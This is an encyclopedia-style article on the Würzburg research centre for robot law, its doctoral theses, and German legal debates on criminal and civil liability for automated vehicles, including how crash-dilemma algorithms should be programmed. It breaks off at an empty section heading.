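# Eric Hilgendorf's doctoral students and their influence on German-language robot law

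## The Würzburg research centre and the people trained there

Robot law (in German, *Robotrecht*) deals with the legal questions that robots, automated vehicles and AI systems raise, such as who pays when a machine injures someone, whether anybody deserves punishment for it, and who may use the data the machine has collected. Eric Hilgendorf, who holds a chair of criminal law at the University of Würzburg in Bavaria, founded a research centre for these questions in 2010. It consists mainly of doctoral students, usually about ten at a time. Some of the lawyers who trained under him are now professors.

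Hilgendorf studied philosophy, modern history and law in Tübingen. He took his first doctorate in philosophy, with a thesis on argumentation in jurisprudence, and his second in law. According to the University of Würzburg's *Leiter der Forschungsstelle*, the law thesis dealt with criminal producer liability in the "risk society", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society preoccupied with hazards of its own making. The university's *Aktuelle Publikationsliste* (2025) dates that thesis to 1992, so Hilgendorf had been working on producer liability for almost two decades before he had a robot centre. He came to Würzburg in 2001, after four years as a professor in Constance. His chair there covers information law and legal informatics as well as criminal law, which helps to explain why his students write so much about data protection.

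### From a wheelchair to automated cars

The centre grew out of a research grant. In April 2010 the university's newsletter announced that the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research, was giving 200,000 euros to a project called "Robotics and Law". Hilgendorf and Klaus Schilling, a Würzburg computer scientist who specialises in robotics, initiated the project and planned to work on it for three years with researchers from Tübingen and Bonn, among others.

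The announcement, Uni-Intern's *Rechte und Pflichten von Robotern* (2010), opens with a hypothetical case. An elderly man who walks with difficulty tells his self-driving wheelchair to take him into town. On the way it swerves around an obstacle and brings down a cyclist, who suffers severe head injuries. The man, the manufacturer and the programmer could each be responsible, but the law in 2010 offered little guidance on how to decide among them. Susanne Beck, then a research assistant at Hilgendorf's chair and a member of the project, pointed out that the insurance was also unsatisfactory, because insurers treated such a vehicle like a moped and ignored the fact that it steered itself.

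Some Parkinson's patients with a brain pacemaker had developed a stronger sex drive, and in the announcement Beck also asked whether such a patient would be criminally responsible for a sexual assault. She told the newsletter that the project was mainly meant to identify the problems and start a discussion, and that it might end with a practical handbook.

The grant lasted longer than planned. Beck, Kusche and Valerius (2020), in *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht*, a volume for the centre's tenth anniversary, give the funding period as 2010 to 2016. They write that the project soon raised so many open legal questions that Hilgendorf founded the centre to house the work, and that it was the first institution of its kind in Germany. The University of Würzburg's *The research centre about itself* dates the founding to mid-2010. The centre was called "RobotRecht" until the beginning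 of 2025, when it became the Research Centre for AI and Robot Law.

The centre's early work concerned the approval of robots and liability for them. In ALMA, an EU project on keeping older people mobile, it examined whether a high-tech wheelchair could obtain official approval. It soon turned to automated driving, cooperating with Audi from 2013 and, from 2014, with Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler in AdaptIVe, an EU project on automated vehicles. In 2018 it joined partners at the Technical University of Munich in a DFG project on proving accountability in traffic, and also began a cooperation with the supplier Bosch. Hilgendorf also sat on the federal transport ministry's round table on automated driving and on its ethics commission for automated and connected driving. Other projects at the centre dealt with assistance systems for factory workers and software for farming.

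These contacts were part of the purpose of the centre, which received a German innovation award in 2015. According to Land der Ideen's *RobotRecht research centre*, the Würzburg lawyers advise manufacturers and users on legal risks early and so help developers bring their products to market. Beck and colleagues credit the partnerships with keeping the legal analysis close to practice, which is a claim about method and choice of problems. Working with industry might make the lawyers lenient towards it, but neither Beck and colleagues nor the university describes a carmaker influencing a legal conclusion, and a list of joint projects cannot show that one did.

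In their preface, Beck and colleagues say the centre wants to help develop proven law in a way that favours innovation, while also limiting technical progress where necessary. This assumes that existing law mostly works but needs adapting. All three editors come from Würzburg, so this is a self-description, and the dissertations are better evidence of whether the centre pursues this aim.

### The legal terms

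The wheelchair case illustrates most of the vocabulary those dissertations use. The old man, the manufacturer and the programmer could each be the *person behind the machine*, the human or company that may have to answer for harm a machine causes. None of them wanted to hurt the cyclist, so a prosecutor would have to rely on negligence. German criminal law punishes negligence only where a statute expressly provides for it, as the Criminal Code does for causing death or bodily injury.

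Someone acts negligently by breaching a *duty of care*, the standard of conduct the law expects of a careful person in the same role. The harm must also have been foreseeable and avoidable through careful conduct. A criminal court also asks whether the accused was personally capable of meeting the standard. If the manufacturer had skipped the tests of the obstacle-avoidance system, that would be an obvious candidate for a breach. So would the old man's decision to send the wheelchair through a crowd against the manual's instructions.

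Courts derive the standard of care from statutes, technical norms and the practice of prudent people in the trade, and new regulation can affect it. Brian Valerius, a criminal lawyer who qualified in Würzburg, gives a current example in *Interview mit Prof. Dr. Brian Valerius* (Braun and Wichert, 2025). The EU's AI Act contains no criminal offences, but an operator who ignores the duties it imposes may thereby breach the duty of care, and may then be punishable for negligence if the system injures or kills someone.

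Road traffic kills people every year, but a driver who follows the rules is not negligent merely for taking part in it. Lawyers call this a *permitted risk* (*erlaubtes Risiko*), a danger that one may lawfully create if one takes the required precautions. If the wheelchair's maker had taken every precaution the law could require and the cyclist had still fallen, nobody would deserve punishment for the injury. Criminal liability for such injuries therefore depends heavily on how much residual danger from machines a society is prepared to permit, and on who decides this.

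A manufacturer that is not punished under criminal law may still have to pay compensation. In civil law, *product liability* is a manufacturer's obligation to compensate people harmed by its faulty products, and German law provides two routes to it. Under the Product Liability Act, the manufacturer is liable for a defect regardless of fault, unless it shows that nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale. Under general tort law, the manufacturer must have been at fault, but the courts help the victim by requiring the manufacturer to disprove fault. The defendant is usually a company in both cases.

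Criminal product liability is harsher than civil liability and harder to establish. It has no specific statute; prosecutors use the ordinary offences of causing death or injury. German criminal law also punishes only human beings, so they must identify the individual in the company whose conduct caused the harm. In the leading case, in 1990, the Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of managers who had failed to recall a leather spray after customers reported breathing trouble. Hilgendorf finished his thesis two years later.

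*Justifying necessity*, in section 34 of the Criminal Code, makes an otherwise criminal act lawful if it averts a present danger that no milder means could avert, and if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it damages. Someone who smashes a car window to rescue a child from the heat acts lawfully. On the prevailing view, the rule does not permit killing an innocent person to save another, or even several others, because all human lives rank equally and cannot be added together.

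*Excusing necessity*, in section 35, is a concession to human weakness. A shipwrecked sailor who pushes another off a plank that can carry only one acts unlawfully, but he is not blamed because he was under extreme pressure. The excuse covers only dangers to the life, limb or liberty of the person acting, a relative or someone else close to them. The victim may use self-defence against an act that is merely excused, but not against one that is justified.

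### The dissertations

The University of Würzburg's *Doctorates at the Robotics Law Research Centre* lists seventeen completed theses. They are grouped below by main subject, though a few would fit in two groups.

| Subject | Author | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Jochen Feldle | Emergency algorithms and life-and-death dilemmas in automated traffic |
| Vehicles | Ulrich Honecker | Manufacturers' criminal and civil liability for deaths in unavoidable accidents |
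| Vehicles | Lennart Lutz | Automated driving, dashcams and the storage of data usable as evidence |
| Vehicles | Tino Haupt | Access to vehicle data |
| Medicine | Susanne Beck | Stem cell research and criminal law |
| Medicine | Lisa Blechschmitt | Physicians' liability in robot-assisted surgery |
| Medicine | Inci Demir | Mobile health applications |
| Medicine | Florian Münch | Autonomous systems in hospitals: data protection and criminal law |
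| Drones | Severin Löffler | Combat and surveillance drones in criminal law |
| Data | Berthold Haustein | Possibilities and limits of data ownership |
| Data | Xiaoyan Huang | Data security and data protection in networked industry |
| Data | Paul Vogel | Data protection and learning systems |
| Robots and AI in general | Jan-Philipp Günther | Liability of the users and manufacturers of robots |
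| Robots and AI in general | Christian Haagen | Liability for AI and duties of care in developing and marketing it |
| Robots and AI in general | Anna Lohmann | AI in criminal law |
| Robots and AI in general | Nicolas Woltmann | Social bots and the personification of technical systems |
| Theory of risk | Annika Schömig | Hazards, risks and risk classes in criminal law |

Feldle's subject is the *emergency algorithm*, programming that sets in advance how a vehicle acts in an unavoidable accident. In a *dilemma*, one legally protected interest can be saved only by sacrificing another of equal rank, typically one life for another.

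Manufacturers' liability, Hilgendorf's old subject, comes up in this list less often than the centre's reputation might lead one to expect. Günther and Honecker write expressly about it, and Haagen writes about the care that companies owe when they develop and market AI. Blechschmitt's thesis is also about liability, but that of doctors. Data is at least as common a theme. Lutz's and Haupt's theses, which count as work on vehicles, deal with what a car records and who may see it.

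The newer projects focus on liability again. Daniel Nikol is comparing liability for AI internationally and Thomas Steur is examining telemedicine, while the University of Würzburg's *Staff of the Forschungsstelle* lists Christian Kleindopff as an external candidate working on drivers who use assistance systems. Baran Kızılırmak, who came from a university post in Turkey on a German scholarship, has already finished his thesis under Hilgendorf on criminal liability in offences involving AI-driven autonomous systems. His thesis is missing from the list of seventeen, so seventeen is a minimum.

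### Who counts as a student

Susanne Beck, one of the best-known people from Würzburg, wrote her doctoral thesis on stem cell research, not robots. She completed it in 2006, four years before the centre existed, and the university evidently added it to the centre's list afterwards. The thesis first made her an expert in stem cell research. In an opinion submitted to a Bundestag hearing on the Stem Cell Act, *Stellungnahme zur rechtlichen Bewertung des Stammzellgesetzes* (Beck, 2007), she described the German rules as especially strict by European standards.

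After some time at a college in Zhuhai, China, Susanne Beck returned to Würzburg. *Beck, Susanne 1977-*, her entry in the criminological database KrimDok, lists her on the staff of Hilgendorf's chair from 2008 to 2012. The robotics project took place in those years. Judging by the dates alone, her work on robot law began with that job and owes little to her thesis.

Carsten Kusche wrote his doctorate under Hilgendorf on self-doping by athletes and its punishment under Germany's Anti-Doping Act, and defended it in November 2019, according to the University of Mannheim's *Lebenslauf Jun.-Prof. Dr. Carsten Kusche*. He worked at Hilgendorf's chair almost without a break from 2008 to January 2023, first as a student assistant and then as a researcher. The centre's list does not include his thesis, but the university lists him among the centre's former members. His writing on technology is mostly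 about online platforms and fake news.

Valerius is harder to classify. He took his law degree, doctorate and *habilitation*, a post-doctoral qualification that traditionally leads to a German professorship, in Würzburg. Neither of his theses was about robots. His doctoral thesis, from 2004, was on police investigations in internet communication services, and his habilitation thesis, from 2009, was on the weight of cultural values in criminal law (University of Passau, *Professor Brian Valerius*). *Multiculturalism in Criminal Law*, a university press release on the habilitation thesis (Bartsch, 2009), summarises its position on honour killings and circumcision but does not mention a supervisor.

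That point is also missing from the other biographical accounts. Valerius had certainly worked closely with Hilgendorf by 2005, when they published a textbook on computer and internet crime with Thomas Frank. Hilgendorf probably supervised one or both theses, given the faculty and the subjects, but the documented ties are training at the same university and long co-authorship. Valerius therefore belongs only loosely to the Würzburg group, meaning Hilgendorf's doctoral students and former staff.

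Two other criminal lawyers, Frank Peter Schuster and Jan Joerden, wrote chapters on machines and criminal responsibility for the anniversary volume. They are Hilgendorf's colleagues, and neither is listed among the centre's doctorates or former members. In Joerden's case, further evidence is that Hilgendorf, with Hochmayr and others, edited *Liberalität und Verantwortung*, the collection of essays for Joerden's seventieth birthday.

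## Who answers when a machine causes harm

The Würzburg lawyers who write about negligence mostly think that existing law can deal with machines, provided somebody spells out what manufacturers, keepers and drivers have to do. Brian Valerius argues for this view in a chapter of Hilgendorf's *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (2017), a collection of talks from two Würzburg conferences on technology law. He sees no need to rebuild the theory of liability for self-driving cars, and thinks lawyers should first try applying existing principles to them.

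Criminal law applies here only when somebody gets hurt, because negligent damage to property is not an offence in Germany. The court then compares the accused's conduct with what a careful person in the same role would have done, given what such a person could have known before the accident.

Technical standards help to describe that careful person, but Valerius treats them only as an indication of due care. A guideline records the state of science and technology when it was written, or sometimes earlier, and the technology keeps changing. A manufacturer that fully complies with an outdated guideline may therefore still be negligent.

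### Manufacturer, keeper and driver

German law has special offences for food and medicines that apply before anyone is harmed. Valerius finds none for making vehicles, which leaves only the ordinary negligence offences. The courts draw on civil product liability law to define a manufacturer's duties. The manufacturer must design and build the car properly, give adequate instructions, and monitor the product after the sale, recalling it if necessary. An avoidable programming error or weak protection against hackers could breach these duties. If the software matched the state of the art when the manufacturer installed it, installing it was not a breach, though later discoveries may still require a recall.

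The keeper, usually the owner, has to supervise the car as a source of danger. A keeper who skips recommended servicing or lends out the car with broken sensors may have to answer for any resulting injuries.

The driver's duties shrink as the car takes over, but some remain for as long as the driver must be able to resume control. A driver cannot excuse speeding by blaming a faulty cruise control, or excuse setting off in winter with snow on the sensors by saying that the car drives itself. A driver so tired that he falls asleep just before he has to take over was negligent in setting out at all. Valerius recalls relying on his own car's distance warning as he rolled backwards out of a parking space in neutral, and noticing rather late that it worked only in reverse gear.

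Lennart Lutz, another of the Würzburg doctoral students, argues in an article that Valerius cites that a driver whom the law expressly allows to stop monitoring the car cannot be at fault when it malfunctions. Özcan (2025) explains in *Automatisierte Fahrzeuge und strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, a dissertation from Kiel, that legislation has since allowed people in some automated cars to turn away from the traffic under certain conditions, and that they are then no longer potentially liable.

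Valerius also gives an example in which nobody is liable. A child standing between parked cars jumps out directly in front of an automated vehicle, and neither the driver nor the vehicle could have detected the child. If everyone involved took the required care, the injury is a misfortune, even though people would like to find someone to blame.

Now suppose a working sensor would have picked up the child's movement, but the sensor had been faulty for weeks and the keeper ignored the warning before lending out the car. On Valerius's principles, the keeper has breached the duty to supervise the vehicle. Several people can be responsible for the same injury, so the driver may also be liable if the fault was recognisable and the driver could reasonably be expected to check. The prosecutor would still have to show that a working sensor would have prevented the injury. If the child appeared too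 late for any car to stop, the keeper's carelessness made no difference. If the court cannot tell, it must resolve the doubt in favour of the accused.

### Criminal and civil duties

Valerius expects the difficulty of proving causation to help manufacturers in particular. They can often argue that the accident would have happened even with a properly functioning system, and a prosecutor will often be unable to refute this. The civil rules on fault and proof are more favorable to the victim.

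He does not want criminal courts to catch up by simply copying the civil duties, and he cites medicine as a warning. Civil courts developed strict standards there so that injured patients could obtain compensation, and criminal courts largely adopted them, although a convicted doctor faces a fine or prison. He sees a parallel with automated driving, which, like medical treatment, should reduce danger overall but may still injure an individual in a situation that is hard to assess.

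To narrow criminal liability, Valerius considers punishing only gross negligence, but he doubts that the law should require less care where the risks are high and lives are at stake. He prefers to limit the duties themselves. Criminal courts could consider only duties that a statute expressly lays down, or only "essential" ones, though he admits that "essential" is vague. His constitutional argument is that people must be able to tell from the law what is punishable, which is difficult when duties come from many sources, some unwritten.

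This fits awkwardly with his view of technical standards. Confining criminal liability to written duties would give manufacturers certainty, but he expects written rules to go out of date. He leaves the search for better criteria open.

Meanwhile, the civil rules are becoming stricter. Member states must put the new EU Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely, though this does not help prosecutors in criminal cases. The directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, so the civil law discussed in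 older dissertations, such as Jan-Philipp Günther's on the liability of users and manufacturers, will apply to fewer and fewer machines.

### Beck and shared responsibility

Susanne Beck also works within the existing law of negligence. In her chapter of a Hanover volume on autonomous driving, as summarised in Tegel's review (*Buchrezension*, 2018), she argues that making, selling or using a self-driving car may lead to criminal liability, and that the first task is to set rules for when using one is a permitted risk. While there are still few of these cars on the road, she wants everyone involved to take special care and the human to be ready to intervene at any time. This is stricter on drivers than Lutz's position, though she limits it to a test phase.

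Her other main theme is what happens to responsibility when many people share it. A biography from the Silbersalz Festival lists the "responsibility diffusion caused by AI" as a focus of her work for over a decade. One company may supply a car's sensors, another its software and a third the training data. A carmaker then assembles the parts, and a customer may skip an update. If the car crashes, each contribution may look harmless, and it may be impossible to tell which one caused the crash.

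German criminal law partly answers this question with the principle of reliance, as Kızılırmak (2025) explains in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*. People who work together may assume that the others are doing their jobs properly, unless there are concrete signs to the contrary or a duty to supervise. An engineer therefore does not have to check every colleague's work, but it can also happen that nobody is responsible because all of them reasonably relied on one another.

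An *electronic person* would be a machine with its own legal status, which could bear liability alone and hold assets to compensate victims. Beck wrote about the advantages and disadvantages of this idea in 2013 and returned to it in 2016 in an article that also covered negligence and the diffusion of liability. The titles of these two works do not show whether she supports it. The European Parliament presented the idea as an option in 2017, but the European Commission left it out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as Weigend notes in *Forms of Robot Liability* (2024).

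### Three shortcuts that Kızılırmak rejects

Baran Kızılırmak's dissertation is the most general treatment of the question to come out of Würzburg. It covers all kinds of autonomous systems because he thinks the difficulty for criminal law comes from the loss of human control and would remain if something else replaced today's AI. Before turning to negligence, he examines three alternatives to looking for a careless human.

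The first option is to hold the machine itself liable. Kızılırmak objects that it has no will, cannot reason morally and does not understand what it does, so it cannot "act" in the sense criminal law requires. A legal fiction could get around this, as it does for companies, but deciding which systems should count as persons would be hard. A register would not help much, since anyone can copy software, divide it and put it back together.

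Strict liability, which requires no fault, works in civil law because the aim there is compensation and people can insure against the risk. Punishment requires personal guilt, which rules out strict liability in criminal law, as well as comparisons with employers who pay for their employees' mistakes or with the ancient rules on the owners of slaves and animals. Kızılırmak acknowledges that this leaves a "retribution gap". If a self-driving taxi causes a fatal pile-up, he doubts that an apology and a five-figure payment will persuade the families that justice has been done. Companies can also budget for such payments.

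Indirect perpetration applies to someone who commits a crime through another person, for instance by tricking a nurse into injecting poison. Some scholars want to extend the doctrine to people who use AI systems for crimes. Kızılırmak disagrees, because it requires control over another human being's will, and a machine has none. The dispute makes little practical difference, since someone who deliberately uses a robot to kill is liable anyway, just as if he had used a dog or poison.

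### When permitted risk leaves nobody liable

That leaves negligence, where the standard defence is that nobody could have foreseen what a self-learning machine would do. Kızılırmak replies that the unpredictability is itself foreseeable. Someone who lets a tiger out of a zoo cannot know whom it will attack, but can expect it to attack somebody, though not to cause a plague. Gless, Silverman and Weigend argue similarly in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* that anyone who lets a self-learning robot loose among people has reason to expect that it may get out of control.

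Kızılırmak therefore argues that the analysis should start when somebody hands a task over to the machine. A court can assess a commuter's decision to switch on the automated system on a snowy day, even if he sits back afterwards. He may have acted lawfully, but he cannot avoid that assessment by calling himself a passenger.

The duty of care also grows with experience. Before 2015, Kızılırmak says, it might have been unreasonable to expect developers of robot vacuum cleaners to plan for people asleep on the floor. Now that such a machine has caught someone's hair, they must plan for this. A company that has found a reasonable way to reduce a danger has to use it, even if its competitors do not. He sees that this rule could discourage companies from looking for dangers, and suggests that the legislature should require them to look.

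A risk is permitted only if the manufacturer has rigorously tested the system, monitored it, updated it and warned users about known and possible dangers, and no other feasible measure would have reduced the harm. Society must also be willing to tolerate the remaining danger. If these conditions are met and somebody is still hurt, nobody is criminally liable, although strict civil liability may still apply.

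Kızılırmak wants courts to adjust the required care to the risk and to the system's usefulness. A system with no real social value should be allowed to create only low or moderate risks, and only with great care. A useful system should be allowed to create greater risks if the care increases with them. The permitted risk should be minimal for people who have nothing to do with the system.

He does not accept good accident statistics as a general excuse. A manufacturer that relies on cameras alone, to save money or for looks, may be liable if additional sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with lasers, would have prevented the crash. If the door of a self-driving bus traps a child's hand, a court would have to ask whether the manufacturer had tested the door properly, even if accidents had fallen overall.

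The scheme lists what a court should weigh but gives much less guidance on how to weigh it. Kızılırmak himself doubts that societies deliberately decide which risks to accept, and cites smartphones, which people adopted without much debate about privacy. He also points out that the few large companies that advance the state of the technology are the ones that must meet the standard it sets.

Kızılırmak and Valerius both treat compliance with standards as only an indication of care. Valerius worries about punishing too much and would narrow the duties. Kızılırmak worries that people will hide behind permitted risk, and accepts liability where someone's conduct increased the risk, even if it is not certain that proper conduct would have prevented the harm. On that theory, the keeper with the faulty sensor could be guilty even if the court could not tell whether a working one would have saved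 the child. Kızılırmak acknowledges that under the prevailing view the keeper would be acquitted. His approach makes convictions possible when a machine's workings are opaque, but it also means punishing some people whose carelessness may have made no difference.

### Hilgendorf's proposed offence

Kızılırmak's last chapter assesses a new offence that his supervisor, Hilgendorf, has proposed. It would be a crime to put dangerous products on the market without adequate safety measures. A prosecution would be possible only if harm then occurred, such as bodily injury or serious damage to property. Because the harm would be merely a condition of punishment, the prosecutor would not have to prove that the accused foresaw it.

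A 1971 alternative draft for the German Criminal Code is a precedent of sorts. It provided for up to five years in prison for selling mass-produced medicines that the testing agency had not approved. Drink-driving law similarly punishes dangerous conduct even if no accident happens. Hilgendorf has also suggested an approval body for automated systems, modelled on Germany's technical inspection associations.

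Kızılırmak calls the proposal pragmatic but raises several objections. Companies might just tick boxes and leave the thinking to the inspectors. The offence would cover manufacturers' products but not a harmful bot that someone writes at home and releases on the internet. It is also unclear whether privacy violations should count as harm. Hilgendorf says there should be a debate about whether the offence is necessary, since criminal law is a last resort. The proposal qualifies the claim that existing law is enough, because a new offence would be pointless if ordinary negligence already covered every manufacturer who deserves punishment.

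### The responsibility gap

Thomas Weigend, a criminal lawyer from outside the Würzburg group, doubts that more precise duties can solve the problem. He sees a "responsibility gap" because so many people contribute to a robot that investigators may never find the one who made the mistake, and because a self-learning machine can cause harm even when everyone did what they could to avoid it.

Weigend agrees with Kızılırmak that punishing today's robots makes no sense, and considers holding companies responsible instead. In Germany, companies can receive only administrative fines, and only if leading managers commit offences or culpably fail to prevent those of employees. A draft law with harsher sanctions failed in 2021 because the governing coalition could not agree on it. For countries that do punish companies, Weigend proposes a special rule for robot malfunctions that nobody can trace to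 a particular person. It would apply if the company controlled the robot, benefited from it and was at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising it.

Because of that requirement, his rule closes only half of the gap. It would cover a company that let a car's software keep learning unsupervised, even if no single employee was clearly to blame, but not a company that did everything right. In the latter case, the child between the parked cars would still be the victim of a misfortune. Valerius might not object to much of this, since he thinks the immunity of companies is probably the most important practical difference between civil and criminal liability for manufacturers.

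Others would leave more of the problem to administrative and civil law. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Hörnle (2024) says exposing people to an unpredictable robot could be treated as negligent while such robots are new. In the long run she prefers strict licensing and compensation without proof of fault, and would not punish people merely for developing and selling machines that learn. Hilgendorf's offence is narrower than what she rejects, because it targets inadequate safety measures, but it too would require someone to decide which measures are adequate.

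In his Kiel dissertation, Mustafa Enes Özcan concentrates on cases where no rule settles whether a risk is permitted, which he calls "unregulated permitted risk". He examines whether the balancing test of justifying necessity, fundamental rights or social morality could provide a standard. He argues that the stakes are higher than with human drivers, because one driver's lapse affects one traffic situation while one manufacturer's error can affect many.

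Lawyers often say that human error causes up to 90 per cent of accidents, and Özcan names Beck among those who cite the figure. In the federal statistics, he finds only 67 per cent for accidents with injuries. The lower figure matters to the argument about permitted risk because the danger automated cars create is harder to justify if they can prevent fewer accidents.

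## Whom may a car be programmed to hit

An automated car comes round a bend at a lawful speed. Two pedestrians have walked into its lane, and it is too close to stop. The car will kill them if it stays in its lane, but if it swerves, it will kill a bystander on the pavement.

If a human were driving, swerving would be unlawful, since justifying necessity does not cover it, but a court might not punish the driver. Excusing necessity does not extend to rescuing strangers, but many German lawyers accept an unwritten excuse for people who sacrifice a few strangers to save a larger number. They discussed it mainly in connection with the post-war trials of asylum doctors, who said they had given up some patients to the Nazi killing programme to save the others. Jan Joerden, in a chapter of Hilgendorf's 2017 volume, thinks this excuse would apply under the prevailing view, but von Ungern-Sternberg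 (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, thinks that under the same view a driver who actively steers towards someone who was not in danger generally has no excuse.

The question has hardly mattered so far, because human drivers react by reflex in such situations. Frank Peter Schuster knows of no real precedent.

A programmer, by contrast, makes the choice long before the accident and is in no danger. Joerden argues that nobody can claim an excuse in advance for pressure they are not under. Beck agrees and adds that the programmer has no close relationship with the car's future passengers. Without an excuse, the programmer's liability depends on whether the programming itself is lawful. Under German law, someone who foresees and accepts a death acts intentionally, so Schuster warns that programming a fatal swerve could count as manslaughter and lead to several years in prison.

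### The ban on weighing lives

The constitutional background is a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act. The provision would have allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane that terrorists were about to use as a weapon. The court held that the state would be using the innocent passengers as a mere means of saving people on the ground, which violates their human dignity. It made no difference that the passengers might have only minutes to live, or that many more people might die on the ground.

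The judgment limits what parliament may authorise. It does not directly decide whether a programmer commits a crime, and Hilgendorf denies that it settled how criminal law should treat conflicts of life against life. Joerden doubts that the ban can hold when the numbers are extremely unequal, for instance if the plane is heading for a nuclear power station next to a large city. He would keep it for small differences, such as two lives against one.

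Hilgendorf's volume contains four chapters on what follows for cars. Beck is the only one of their writers who is a former student of his. Jochen Feldle, who did the editorial work on the volume, wrote his 2018 dissertation on emergency algorithms.

### Joerden and Schuster

Joerden compares the programmer to a railway switchman, a textbook figure in German criminal law since Hans Welzel described the case in 1951. A runaway goods wagon is about to hit a passenger train. The switchman can divert it onto a siding, where it will kill a few workers instead, but German law forbids him to do so.

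This result rests on two premises. The first is that lives cannot be weighed against each other. The second, which lawyers often leave unstated, is that a duty not to kill takes priority over a duty to rescue when the interests at stake are of equal rank. Without the second premise, the switchman would be free to choose if there were five people on each track. Joerden defends it by arguing that nobody should escape an emergency at the expense of an innocent third party.

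The car in the example must therefore stay in its lane, even though the two pedestrians will die. If the software steered it towards the pavement, a relative of the bystander could lawfully use force against the car to stop it.

Joerden also rejects letting a random generator choose. Only one of the two options is lawful, so a generator would be no more acceptable than one that chose between driving through town at 50 and at 100 kilometres an hour. He does not think permitted risk can justify swerving either. Its classic case is a firefighter who throws a child from a fifth-floor window because the child would otherwise certainly burn. The firefighter takes the last chance to save that child, whereas a swerving car kills one person to save others.

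The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued that programming is different because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. Any of us might be one of the two pedestrians or the bystander, so they considered a program that minimises deaths to be in everyone's interest, much like a vaccination campaign. Joerden answers that someone who plants a time bomb does not know the victims either, and that nobody designs a vaccine to kill one person in order to save several. He also asks why people who want to reduce traffic risks are not as enthusiastic about speed limits.

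In his reply to him, Schuster says openly that his task is to take the side of the new technology. He accepts that all lives rank equally, but he thinks the comparison with the switchman fails for two other reasons. First, the switchman would take a secure position away from the workers on the siding, whereas nobody yet has such a position when a programmer writes the software. Second, the switchman can choose not to act, but the programmer acts either way, because braking without steering is also a command that someone has to write. In a bend, it is not even clear whether driving straight on means following the lane or carrying on into the field.

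Schuster therefore sees a collision between two duties not to kill. The law cannot demand the impossible, so it should not punish someone who has to break one of these duties. He compares the programmer to someone in the crowd at the 2010 Love Parade disaster who is pushed from behind until he must step on one of two people who have fallen. On this view, the programmer could make the car swerve to spare the larger number.

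Unlike the person in the crowd, who cannot get out, the programmer can decline the job. Joerden relies on this difference, arguing that people can always fulfil every duty to refrain by doing nothing. Schuster concedes the difference but thinks that declining would gain nothing, since some three thousand people would go on dying on German roads every year. Those deaths are a good reason to build the cars, but they do not show that the cars need to swerve into bystanders.

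Schuster's second argument avoids the problem. A program that lowers everyone's risk of becoming a victim creates no danger that the law disapproves of, so the law should not attribute the resulting death to the programmer. He calls this approach conceivable but does not claim to have proved it. He would make an exception if the two pedestrians had run into the road wilfully, because it would then be unfair to make an uninvolved bystander bear the consequences of their behaviour.

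Another dissertation from the Würzburg centre, probably Ulrich Honecker's judging by its subject, discusses permitted risk and the collision of duties to refrain as ways of protecting developers from punishment. It also aims to find programming rules that minimise the manufacturer's civil liability.

### Hilgendorf and Beck

Hilgendorf agrees with Joerden that killing an innocent person in an emergency is always unlawful, whatever the numbers, but he thinks the number of deaths still matters legally. If one death were legally as bad as many, nobody could object to a "Bavaria-friendly" algorithm that makes cars kill as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it. He therefore distinguishes degrees of unlawfulness. Every killing remains a wrong, but the law requires as few killings as possible.

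Hilgendorf points out that the number of lives already matters elsewhere in German law. A judge may consider the number of victims when sentencing a murderer. Police who can carry out an operation in two equally effective ways must choose the one that endangers one bystander rather than the one that endangers five.

He illustrates the rule with three children who jump in front of a car. If the car doesn't steer, it will hit all three. It can steer right and hit two, or left and hit one. All three are already in the same danger, so the car must steer left.

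Before the car swerves, it threatens only the two pedestrians, not the bystander on the pavement. Swerving would redistribute the chances of survival at the bystander's expense, so Hilgendorf wants the software to keep the car in its lane, even though two people die instead of one. He admits that popular morality is not entirely clear on this point. Joerden reaches the same result, but Hilgendorf would not describe it as merely letting the pedestrians die. He argues that killing someone by driving into them is an act, since otherwise most traffic offences would be omissions.

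The distinction depends on when one assesses the danger. Hilgendorf assesses it when the car has to react. But he also says that the pilot of a crashing airliner must aim for a thinly populated area, even if this kills a few people there, and he treats everyone on the ground as equally endangered while the plane is still far away. Schuster could say the same of road users when the car is being programmed, since any accident is still far off. If the danger should be assessed then, the bystander loses the special protection.

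Hilgendorf combines these degrees of wrong with an extended version of permitted risk. According to Joerden, Hilgendorf understands permitted risk as a limit on negligence. Joerden objects that a programmer who knowingly programs a car to make a fatal swerve is not merely negligent.

Beck concentrates on negligence. She expects choices between one life and another to be rare, with most dilemmas involving different degrees of injury or damage, and she asks who may be at fault for putting a car on the road when it could face such a dilemma. Everybody involved can foresee that these situations will occur at some point. If foreseeability were enough for liability, nobody could build or use the cars, and society would lose the gain in safety. In her view, liability depends on how much care each person took and how much risk is permitted.

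The programmer is most at risk of being held responsible because he sets the limits within which the machine operates. Beck considers four options for the programmer. He could leave the situation unprogrammed or install a random generator, but neither would free him from responsibility, since he can foresee the problem. He could let the user choose the settings, which might make the user responsible if the user understood the consequences. Or he could decide himself. Like Schuster, Beck regards both staying in the lane and swerving as active conduct, and she finds it plausible to extend the defence of colliding duties to this case.

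In the example, the programmer would probably go unpunished whichever option he chose, because he has fulfilled one of two equal duties and Beck wants courts to decide against punishment in cases of doubt. That would change if he had used impermissible criteria such as ethnicity or sex, or if better software would have recognised the pedestrians in time to brake. Beck would prefer society or parliament to make the choice, so that programmers do not risk prosecution by making it themselves.

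The dilemma adds little liability for the other people involved. Beck would not blame the driver for failing to take over, because an inattentive human would usually react more slowly than the machine. The seller might have to tell customers that the car does not protect them more than it protects other road users.

### Wörner's objection

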